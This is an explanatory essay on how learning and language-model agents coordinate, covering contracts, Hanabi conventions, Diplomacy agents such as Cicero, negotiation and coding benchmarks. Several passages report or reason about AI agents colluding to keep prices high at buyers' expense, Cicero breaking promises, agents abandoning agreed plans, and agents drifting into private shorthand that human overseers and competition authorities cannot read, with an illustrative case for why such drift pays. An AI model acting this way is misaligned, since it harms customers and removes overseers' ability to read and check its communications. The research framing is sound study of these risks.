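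In a more complicated game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward itself. Agents trained in the ordinary way sometimes settled on poor contracts because they had to judge a contract before anyone had learned how to behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents on randomly drawn contracts before letting them propose and accept contracts. The agents' total reward then matched or exceeded that of a single controller trained to run all of them.

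These agents never needed to talk, but a designer had already chosen the form of their contracts. In the river game, a contract paid a fixed sum for each piece of waste removed, and the learners chose only the sum. Two language agents could in principle write such terms themselves, but they would still need someone to observe what each of them did and enforce the payments. The theorem would not cover them if they had private information.

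### When the agreement harms buyers

Keeping an agreement is better for the players as a group than breaking it, but other people may prefer that they break it. Suppose two shops sell the same product and can charge either 2 or 4 above cost. Four customers will buy at either price. Two more value the product at 3 above cost, so they will buy only at the low price. Customers split equally between the shops if the prices match, and otherwise all go to the cheaper shop.

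If both shops charge the low price, they sell three units each and earn 6. If both charge the high price, they sell two each and earn 8. A shop that undercuts a high-priced rival sells to all six customers and earns 12. This is another prisoner's dilemma. If the shops expect at least a two-thirds chance of another round each time, they can sustain the high price by retaliating against a price cut. As with the two shops that played a stag hunt, the high price earns them 4 more in total but costs their customers 10.

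Talk makes such agreements easier to reach. Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann reported in 2012 that communication between sellers raised prices in laboratory markets. This fits Farrell and Rabin's expectation that price-fixing proposals would work despite each firm's temptation to cheat. The qualities that help an agent in Trust-and-Split, such as proposing a clear plan, keeping to it and punishing anyone who doesn't, would also make it a reliable member of a cartel.

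Forbidding agents to talk might not stop them from colluding. Pairs of S++ agents cooperated without messages, and so did agents trained with Advantage Alignment when they could see each other's values. Sellers can usually see each other's prices, so learners that reciprocate might keep prices high without communicating. If language agents discuss prices, a competition authority can read the transcript, but with learners that don't communicate, it would have to infer the agreement from how they respond when one of them cuts its price.

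## Partners who learned elsewhere

The agents that learned to reciprocate in Trust-and-Split practised against copies of themselves, so both sides of each game learned the same way of cooperating. In an open market, an agent will also meet people and agents that other companies trained separately. The case against talk assumes that all players follow the same equilibrium, and practice against copies does little to ensure this when the partner is a stranger.

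### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. A learner that trains with a copy of itself will settle on some lever, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. Another learner may settle on the seventh. Each policy is optimal with its own copy, but the two learners always score 0 together. Across many pairs of separately trained learners, the average score is 1/10.

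Now suppose one lever pays only 0.9. Self-play will never settle on it, because a learner and its copy can get 1 by both pulling any one of the other nine. Two separately trained learners will therefore pick the same lever one time in nine and average 0.11, although they could get 0.9 by both pulling the lever that pays less.

Other-play is a training method that teaches an agent to pull the 0.9 lever. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but before each game the method randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the copy's view of the game. An agent that favours the fourth lever now faces a partner that favours a random one of the nine interchangeable levers, so it averages 1/9. Relabelling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever because no other lever is like it, so the agent learns to pull it. If *J* is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, self-play maximises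 *J*(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged.

Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play and nothing else distinguishes the options, the other designer can do no better than to use it too. But an other-play agent scores 0 with an ordinary self-play agent, which never pulls the 0.9 lever. The designers still have to agree on a training method, though they no longer have to agree on a lever. (People might use a focal point instead, such as the lever at one end.)

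### Hanabi

Private conventions matter much more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Two players try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see its partner's cards but not its own. On its turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to point out all of its partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Three misplayed cards end the game. Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meanings.

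Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. They then paired agents that had trained separately with the same method.

| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
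| Self-play with both | 24.06 | **22.07** |

The self-play agents' scores fell by about 90% when they played with separately trained partners. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play shuffles the colours during training, which makes it hard to give one colour a secret meaning but leaves the literal meaning of a hint intact. Card prediction requires an agent to estimate whether each of its cards is playable. This ties its play to the information it has about the cards, and helped even more than other-play alone.

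Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an agent trained with both additions and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random seeds, so doing well with separately trained agents of the same type doesn't guarantee doing well with people.

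*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that methods like other-play avoid specialised conventions and fail with partners who use them. Experienced Hanabi players use such conventions. For example, many reserve colour hints for cards to play and rank hints for cards to save.

The same difficulty arises with solvers. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes an experiment that ran counterfactual regret minimisation, a widely used solver, 30 times on a tiny version of Hanabi, from different random starting points. Strategies from runs that settled on different conventions failed to coordinate with each other. To coordinate reliably, agents that use the same solver therefore also need to share a starting point or compare their answers.

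### An instruction in plain words

People who speak the same language share many conventions before they meet. A player who says "I only hint colours when I want you to play the card" can establish in one sentence a convention that separately trained learners would share only by chance. This is a strong reason to expect natural language to help agents play with strangers, even when it doesn't help them play with copies of themselves.

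Hu and Sadigh (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*. Their first game, Say-Select, has five balls, some worth 1 point and the rest −1. Alice can see the values and Bob can't. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or quits. If he takes one, it goes back on the table with a value of −1 and the game continues. A natural solution is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and quit when she repeats a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds solutions that score just as well but use arbitrary codes that a person would struggle to guess.

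Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". A small language model read the instruction and Alice's latest number, and assigned a probability *p* to each of Bob's actions. During training, Bob then chose the action with the highest value of

*Q* + *λ* ln *p*

where *Q* is the reward he has learned to expect from the action and *λ* sets the weight of the instruction. The experiment used *λ* = 0.25. Suppose the language model gives the named ball a probability of 80% and each of the other five actions 4%. The named ball then loses 0.06 points and every other action loses 0.80.

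At the start of training, Alice's numbers mean nothing, so all the balls look equally good to Bob. The smaller deduction leads him to take the ball she names, and Alice learns to name good ones. When she repeats a number, the ball with that number is worth −1. Taking it would score −1.06 and quitting scores −0.80, so Bob quits, although the instruction never mentions quitting. All ten training runs reached this natural solution.

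Hu and Sadigh then trained two Hanabi agents. One was instructed to treat colour hints as a signal to play the cards, and the other to treat rank hints that way. Ten people each played three games in random order: one with an ordinary learned policy, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
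|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | **18.70** | 1 of 10 |

(A lost game counts as 0 here, whereas the board game club kept the points they had scored before losing, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.)

People found the instructed agents no easier to play with until they read the instruction. The benefit came from telling people which convention the agent used, and because the agent was trained on a sentence, a short, accurate description was already available. Ten games per condition is a small sample, but a difference of about 11 points is large. Nobody tested whether a description of the ordinary policy would also have helped people play with it, though that policy would have been harder to describe because it mixed colour and rank hints.

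The words were used only before the game began, to select a convention. Reinforcement learning then worked out how to play well within it. The language model could not have done that alone, since the small model in Say-Select could not work out when Bob should quit.

### Diplomacy without messages

The board game Diplomacy has provided the longest series of tests of talk and learned strategy in one game. Seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by controlling at least 18. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Nothing binds the players to what they said, so their negotiations are cheap talk.

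If a game of Diplomacy ends without an outright winner, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their supply centre count, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%, and one player's gain is always a loss to the others. Diplomacy can therefore show whether talk helps a player win allies, but not whether it raises joint efficiency.

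Researchers often use a "no-press" version of Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages and have to infer each other's intentions from moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, for this version without data from human games. DORA combines a learned policy with a solver. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn, so a neural network proposes a small set of candidates. A second network estimates how good the resulting positions are. The solver then approximates an equilibrium among the candidates, and both networks learn from the result.

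DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, its results depended heavily on who the other six players were. In the table below, SearchBot is an earlier agent that looks ahead using networks trained on human games. The "human-started agent" began with such networks and then improved through self-play.

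| One agent | Six copies of the other agent | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | **36.3%** |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was strong in a group of its own copies but below average as a lone player among agents that had learned from people. It did even worse among copies of an agent trained by the same method in a separate run. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to how alliances work. Two players who attack a third must agree on who attacks and who supports, and the support fails unless it matches the attack exactly. Either arrangement can be stable, and a player who expects the wrong one is useless as an ally.

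Two-player Diplomacy does not have this problem because it is zero-sum, so a player has no allies and an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent.

### Learning human conventions from moves

An agent can also pick up conventions by watching. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, with an agent called Diplodocus. They first trained a network to imitate human moves, and then ran self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitation. Once play settles down, the probability of choosing an order is proportional to

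*τ* × e^(*Q*/*λ*)

where *τ* is the probability that the imitation network gives the order, *Q* is the expected score if the player chooses it, and *λ* is the size of the penalty.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, although B would raise the expected score by 5 percentage points. With a *λ* of 0.1, a simulated player chooses B 15% of the time, close to the human rate of 10%. With a *λ* of 0.01, it chooses B 94% of the time. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of *λ*, which keeps their predicted play fairly human. It then chooses its own orders with a *λ* near zero, to respond to that play as well as possible.

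The researchers entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | **27%** |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% |
| Agent trained only to beat the imitation network | 23% |
| DORA | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but DORA clearly did worse. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

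Diplodocus shows that an agent can learn to fit in with people without exchanging messages, at least in a game where moves carry most of the information. But it needed records of human games, which may not exist for a new task. Hu and Sadigh designed their method for tasks that lack such records but where a person can still write a sentence. Free conversation is harder to learn from scratch than moves are. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that an agent trained only with itself would almost certainly not learn English, however useful its own code might be.

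### How Cicero connected plans and messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a Meta agent that plays the full game and negotiates in English. It combines a language model with a planner whose networks, like those of Diplodocus, learned through self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. The two parts communicate through "intents", which are sets of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to.

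The designers had almost 13 million messages from online games to train the language model on, but the players had not labelled their messages with intents. The orders a player eventually gave were a poor substitute for labels, because the player might have lied in the message or changed plans after a later one. The designers solved this problem in stages.

1. They trained a network to predict two players' orders from their conversation, using only cases in which the players seemed to have been truthful.
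2. For every message, they gave this network the conversation up to that point and added an invented line in which the players agreed. The predicted orders became the message's intent. In a small test, the intent matched the content of the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.
3. They trained the language model to write each message given its intent, the state of the board and the conversation so far.

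During a game, the planner supplies the intent. It predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations, and chooses Cicero's best orders in response. For the other player, it picks the orders that are best for Cicero among those the player is likely to accept. The language model then turns the plan into a message, such as a request for support in taking Bulgaria. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would be strategically harmful. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan at the end of the turn.

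This arrangement makes Cicero mostly honest when it writes, since each message reflects its planned moves at that moment. It can still break a promise if its plan changes later. Honesty can also be a disadvantage in a game with enemies, because a truthful message could warn a neighbour of an attack. The filters exist partly to block such messages.

Experts rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations, before any filtering.

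| Information given to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | **87%** | **93%** | **37%** |

Supplying the intent improved all three ratings, and most of all the fit with the plan and the share of high-quality messages.

Cicero then played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double the human players' average, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played at least two games.

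### Was it the talk or the strategy?

Cicero's results alone don't show how much conversation helped it, because no silent version played in the league. Diplodocus, which played in a silent tournament, allows a rough comparison. If it averaged 27%, its six human opponents averaged about 12%, so like Cicero it scored more than twice as much as the people it played. The players and rules were different, but an agent of this kind can evidently build a similar lead without talking when nobody else can talk either.

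Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied the question directly in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could exchange messages and four could not. The three used ordinary English in a third of the games, only messages about specific moves in another third, and random messages from old games in the rest.

A talker did best when restricted to messages about moves, but even then it earned only 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Drawing France, the easiest power, instead of Russia, a power of middling difficulty, was worth 2.8 centres, or 14 times as much.

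This is good evidence that Cicero's strength does not depend on talking to its own copies, but much weaker evidence about talking to strangers. Seven copies of one agent already share a planner and its conventions, so they have the least to learn from each other's messages. Testing copies of a learner in the lever game would be misleading in the same way, because messages would add nothing between copies, which always match, but could raise the score of separately trained pairs from 0.1 to 1.

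Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, totaling over 200 player-hours. To measure persuasion, they recorded the orders that players planned before talking, used software to extract the suggested moves from the messages, and checked the final orders. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient switched to it from a different plan, and a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the final orders. The software made some errors, so the measures are approximate.

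Cicero won nearly every game, including those against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than human players, who could reliably tell which participant was Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it relied on its strategy and used messages for short-term deals, without building the alliances that top human players build. That seems to explain Cicero's advantage, but Cicero may still have needed messages to win. When everyone else is negotiating, a player who never replies would probably make an unattractive ally, so a good strategy may need competent messages to work, even if they aren't very persuasive.

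Language agents without a trained planner have not done better with negotiation. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested language models in Diplomacy with and without it. o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, held far fewer supply centres when the models could negotiate, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. Over 98% of the messages agreed with the sender's stated objectives, but most of the models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. Possibly o1 was the strongest planner and negotiation let the others combine against it. Because the scores are shares of a fixed total, a loss for o1 is a gain for its rivals, so the result doesn't show that negotiation made the group's play worse. Both models are now old, and stronger ones may negotiate better.

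### When the shared language drifts

English helps strangers coordinate only while both use it in the usual way, and training can change how an agent uses it. In self-play, an agent's reward depends on how a copy of itself responds, so a word can take on any meaning the two copies learn together. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites two examples from 2017. Kottur and colleagues found that agents trained through self-play invented ways of communicating that people couldn't interpret. Lewis and colleagues, who created the game of dividing books, hats and balls, found that even agents that started from human language could gradually drift away from language people understood during self-play.

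The same thing happens to moves. The Diplomacy agents that started from human play and then trained without a penalty became steadily worse at predicting what people would do.

Newer language models start with a much better command of English. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the same item-division game. In each of up to ten rounds, they had the model play 500 games with itself, then trained it further on the conversations with above-average scores. In one version of the game each player received its own points, and in the other both received the total. Sixty crowdworkers also played against the models.

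| Games that ended in agreement | With itself, before | With itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own points** | 7% | 96% | 13% | 77% |
| **Total points** | 7% | 91% | 33% | 64% |

Self-play improved the model's results with people as well as with copies of itself. Much of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules and to stop inventing items, and the training did not appear to teach negotiation tactics. But the model gained more with itself than with people. In the version with shared points, 90% of the trained model's games with itself ended in a division that could not be improved for one player without hurting the other, compared with 38% of its games with people. Human mistakes explain part of this gap. Scores with people in that version also peaked and began to fall before the tenth round of training, which suggests that more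 practice with copies can make an agent a worse partner for others.

The conversations were still in English after training, perhaps because it lasted only ten rounds. With the shared-points objective they grew much longer, and with the own-points objective they became shorter and used fewer different words.

Language can drift without any training. Cicero's designers noted that a language model tends to imitate its own earlier messages, so one short or incoherent message makes the next more likely to be the same. In September 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* reported on a study in which the start-up Emergence ran autonomous agents on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models. The agents developed shorthand and new meanings for words on their own, and in the most extreme case, half of their messages became unintelligible to humans. Such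 messages may still be clear to another agent that has followed the whole conversation, but a newly arrived agent would have much the same difficulty as a human.

Language drift can benefit the agents that share it. Suppose, for illustration, that two agents earn 8 points each per task in plain English and 9 with a private shorthand that saves time, but that an agent used to the shorthand earns only 5 with an outsider. The shorthand then earns more on average as long as fewer than a quarter of the agent's partners are outsiders. An agent that mostly works with the same colleagues would therefore have reason to let its language drift, even though this makes it a poor partner for everyone else. Drift would also weaken one of the safeguards against collusion between sellers, since an authority that obtained the transcript might not be able to read it.

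Designers can apply the remedy that worked for Diplodocus and penalise an agent during training for departing from human language. In the example, the agent loses 1 point with each familiar partner and gains 3 with each outsider. An agent that could recognise its partners might avoid this trade-off by using shorthand with familiar partners and plain English with outsiders, as people do with professional jargon.

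## Why agents that talk miss agreements they could compute

Two agents that write plain English can still miss a deal that either could have worked out alone with both sides' information. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins measured this gap by having the same language models do one task alone with all the information, in pairs that could talk, and in silent pairs.

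### Sharing wood, stone and gold

A game lasts four rounds. In each round, two agents buy from a common supply of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold, at $1, $1.50 and $3 a unit. Each has $18 to spend on at most two of the three resources. Each also has three private projects, which turn particular bundles of resources into points. Unspent money is worth nothing. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then place their orders simultaneously. If the orders together exceed the supply of any resource, both agents get nothing for that round.

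Yao and colleagues measured conflict by dividing the highest possible joint total by the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the whole supply. A ratio of 1 means both agents can get their best result at once. They used ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

In one of the high-conflict scenarios, an agent I will call Mia gets 9 points for every three units of stone, and her partner Leo gets 9 points for every three units of stone plus one of wood.

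Alone, either could buy nine stone and score 27. Together they can score at most 29, if one takes nine stone and the other gets 2 points from a minor project that uses gold. The ratio is therefore 29/54, or 0.54.

This best joint result is very lopsided, and each agent was told to maximise its own total over the four rounds. Leo has no reason to accept 2 points unless he gets the stone in the next round. Taking turns would give each of them an average of 14.5 points per round, while splitting the stone equally gives Mia 9 and Leo 13. Real pairs seldom took turns. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher-scoring agent changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time.

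Agents with compatible goals must still agree on how to divide the resources. In a scenario with a ratio of 1, one agent can score 20 only by buying at least eight stone. The other can score 20 by buying either all the wood or six stone and two gold. Both can score 20 only if the second agent chooses the wood. Yao and colleagues calculate that agents need at least three messages to be sure of a good plan. One agent describes its projects, the other proposes an allocation, and the first confirms it.

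The researchers kept only the scenarios that each model had solved alone, in a single attempt with full information, so the solo success rate is 100% by construction. Each model was therefore capable of solving these scenarios, but the rate doesn't measure how often a model working alone would solve unscreened ones.

### What the conversation achieved

The main experiment had 720 games between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in all six pairings. The silent games paired each model only with a copy of itself, so the comparison below covers only those pairs.

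| | High conflict, silent | High conflict, talking | Compatible goals, silent | Compatible goals, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint efficiency** | 18.0% | 63.2% | 56.8% | 87.2% |
| **Rounds with the best joint result** | 7.5% | 33.0% | 39.7% | 70.2% |
| **Rounds that were not void** | 21.8% | 69.5% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Most of the gain came from avoiding void rounds. Because void rounds score zero, the efficiency of valid rounds is the overall efficiency divided by the share of rounds that were valid. Under high conflict, it was about 83% in silence and 91% with talk. With compatible goals, it was 92% in silence and 96% with talk.

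A fixed rule could also prevent void rounds. If neither agent buys more than half of any resource, their combined orders can't exceed the supply. In Mia and Leo's scenario, this rule yields 22 of the possible 29 points, or 76%, which is more than the average talking pair achieved under high conflict. In the compatible scenario, it yields only 26 of 40, or 65%, because the best plan gives nearly all the stone to one agent and all the wood to the other.

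Under high conflict, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% joint efficiency when paired with each other, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Pairing models from different companies did not cause the collapse in performance seen when separately trained Hanabi agents play together.

### Four ways of missing the best result

Pairs that talked reached the best joint result in about 52% of rounds across all pairings and levels of conflict. Yao and colleagues attribute the misses to four failures, though the evidence is stronger for some than others.

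In half of the games, one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds each time, as if a new partner had arrived. This lowered the rate of best results by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. Sonnet did slightly better without the history, perhaps because it usually kept talking until its messages ran out. Because the experimenters removed the memory deliberately, these results measure the effect of memory rather than a fault in the agents' conversation.

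Memory could also keep a pair on a mediocre plan, which the researchers call anchoring. After a valid round that left room for improvement, agents repeated exactly the same orders 29.2% of the time. The rate was 40.7% when both agents remembered the previous round and 15.9% when one did not. Agents almost never repeated their orders after a void round.

Agents also anchored on early proposals. Sonnet accepted 44% of proposals that specified what it should take, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%, although most such proposals came in the first message, before the agents had exchanged any information. This may not have hurt their results much. When pairs with fixed projects followed such a proposal exactly in the first round, about 60% of them reached the best result, slightly more than the average for all rounds. When the projects changed every round, the figure was about 41%.

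Equal splits of a resource appeared in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds missed the best result, close to the 48% for all rounds when void rounds count as misses. An equal split seems to give up some value in return for a lower chance of a void round.

The most damaging failure was losing track of who had agreed to what. Of all rounds, 15.7% were void, and in 41.7% of these a language-model judge flagged an agent for abandoning a plan it had announced. The judge's definition was broad, counting statements such as "I'm leaning toward" a resource as announced plans. Its agreement with human annotators on this label was moderate to good, but the check covered only 40 rounds.

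In one transcript, an agent proposed to take two stone and eight wood and leave its partner eight stone and two wood. The partner accepted. The plan would have given each of them 9 points, a total of 18 out of a possible 19. But before buying, the proposer started over in its private reasoning and never mentioned the agreement. It ordered all ten wood, aiming for 18 points, and both agents got nothing.

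A player who breaks an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma gains by it, but this agent lost 9 points. In a second transcript, an agent that had agreed to take six stone ordered all ten, then told its partner to use "the remaining stone", although none was left. These look like errors in applying an agreement, not calculated betrayals. But the instructions may have contributed, since their sample reply included the private thought "They might want gold. I should bluff."

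### Revealing both sides' projects

Yao and colleagues tested whether agents fail because they don't know each other's needs. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, they showed both agents all the projects before the agents began to talk.

| | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint efficiency** | 79.6% | **85.3%** |
| **Void rounds** | 12.3% | **8.1%** |
| **Best joint result** | 52.9% | 50.0% |
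| **Equal splits that missed the best result** | 5.0% | **1.7%** |
| **Improvable plans that the pair repeated** | **23.1%** | 46.7% |
| **Conflicting beliefs about the game** | 37.5% | **1.0%** |
| **Abandoned plans** | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Information almost eliminated misunderstandings about the game and made wasteful equal splits rarer. It did little to stop agents from abandoning plans, and anchoring doubled, apparently because the agents settled on a plan early and saw no need to reconsider it. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents still struggle to form a joint plan, keep to it and carry it out.

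The high-conflict games are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a selfish agent may have good reason to refuse the plan with the highest total. The compatible games are better evidence. Both agents could have had their own best result in those games, so self-interest doesn't explain why the rate of best joint results fell from 69.4% to 64.4% when the projects were revealed.

In a small trial with Qwen and Sonnet under high conflict, prompting the agents to begin by sharing their projects raised the rate of best results from 20.7% to 28.8%. Prompting them to reason about each other's goals instead lowered the rate from 20.7% to 16.3%.

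The gap may shrink considerably with better models, since none of the three main models was its developer's strongest at the time. When their goals were compatible, copies of Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the best result in 79.2% of rounds, compared with 43.8% for copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash. The researchers did not test pairs of people.

### Conversations that end too soon

Giving both players the same goal removes self-interest as an explanation. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) did this with games in which each player has private information that is hard to fit into a short message, such as a photograph or a chess position. Each player could send 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, and the experimenters varied the number of turns from 2 to 16.

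With two turns, one player summarises what it sees and the other answers. With sixteen turns, the players could spread the same summary over several messages, so competent players should do at least as well as with two, and better whenever asking a question would help.

The five models mostly failed to benefit from more turns. When one player had to identify the picture that the other was describing, every model did worse when allowed more turns, mainly because the players stopped too early. In the version with photographs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its sixteen turns on average. In a game with questions about a pair of images, its accuracy fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with sixteen. Without private reasoning, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 59.3% with the same increase in turns, so conversation may partly substitute for thinking before answering.

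More turns clearly helped in one game, where the players looked for the only person on both of their lists. But each extra turn also allowed another guess. With sixteen turns, a program that named people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

People who played a similar photograph game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time using about 60 words between them, even though they had more pictures to choose from. The comparison is rough because they spoke aloud and had no word limit. Newer Gemini models showed much the same pattern as the older ones.

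Excessive agreeableness doesn't seem to explain these results. In the chess game, when a Gemini 2.5 model with reasoning accepted its partner's suggested answer, the answer was right at least 90% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues found no single linguistic cause, but their results are consistent with the early stopping that Yao and colleagues saw in GPT-5 mini and Qwen.

### Facts that nobody mentions

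When a group has to make a joint decision, the difficulty can lie almost entirely in combining what its members know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In each task, the facts that all the agents have favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual agents hold.

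In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and that a bridge leads there. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only a different agent knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents don't know that their information differs.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. When Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in the first round on 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

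Revealing everything was much less helpful to the agents buying wood and stone, probably because the tasks differ. Once the evacuation group knows about the dam, it only has to pick the right place, whereas the buyers still have to choose among several good plans and then place two separate orders that fit together.

Telling agents to disclose what they knew helped more than giving them longer to talk. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 23.3% after 15 rounds of discussion and 13.3% after 20, but 46.7% when instructed to share all information. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one with seven.

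A short procedure worked far better, raising GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, even though the agents were not told that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence and voted.

People have the same weakness. On the three tasks Li and colleagues gave to human groups, accuracy was 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone knows than facts only one member knows.

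### Two programmers against one

Software development combines both difficulties, since programmers have to share information and make separate pieces of work fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. Each agent added one feature to its own copy of the same program and could message its partner at any time. The pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

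| Tasks completed, out of 652 | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| **MiniMax M2** | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |

Failures of conversation explain only part of the gap, because a single agent can see all of its own changes, while neither member of a pair could see the other's. Khatua and colleagues also ran pairs without the message channel, which isolates the effect of talking. Messages took up to 20% of the agents' steps but made no statistically significant difference to success.

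The agents' messages did reduce conflicting edits. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases when an agent described its plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents that agree on who edits which lines can still write code that doesn't work together. In one failed task, a pair divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example when a question went unanswered. The first two causes resemble the abandoned plans in the resource game. An agent can't check a promise about code it can't see, so the researchers suggest that agents exchange things they can check, such as the exact interface between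 the two features.

A later run suggests that pairs of agents can do as well as a single agent if they are better organised. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reported pass rates of 51% for pairs that shared a code repository, 56% for a single agent, and 61% for pairs with a leader, a shared task list and a common scratchpad.

### When one planner can see everything

If one person or company owns both agents and can see all their information, the simplest alternative to a conversation is to give everything to a single planner. Agents that talk then have to do as well as that planner, not just better than agents that don't communicate.

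In the resource game, a conventional program could do the planning. Each agent has fewer than 850 possible orders, so there are fewer than 720,000 combinations, and an ordinary computer can check them all in about a second. Talking is much slower: individual replies in the published transcripts took 9 to 17 seconds, so ten replies in turn would take one and a half to three minutes. At GPT-5 mini's average rate, two copies would write about 6,400 tokens per round, about 80% of them in private reasoning. A lone language model also has to reason, so only part of this is due to conversation.

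Dividing the work can save time when the agents work in parallel. In the May coding run, the median task took a single agent 3 minutes 50 seconds and a pair with a shared repository 3 minutes 26 seconds. The organised pairs had a higher success rate but took 4 minutes 23 seconds, longer than a single agent.

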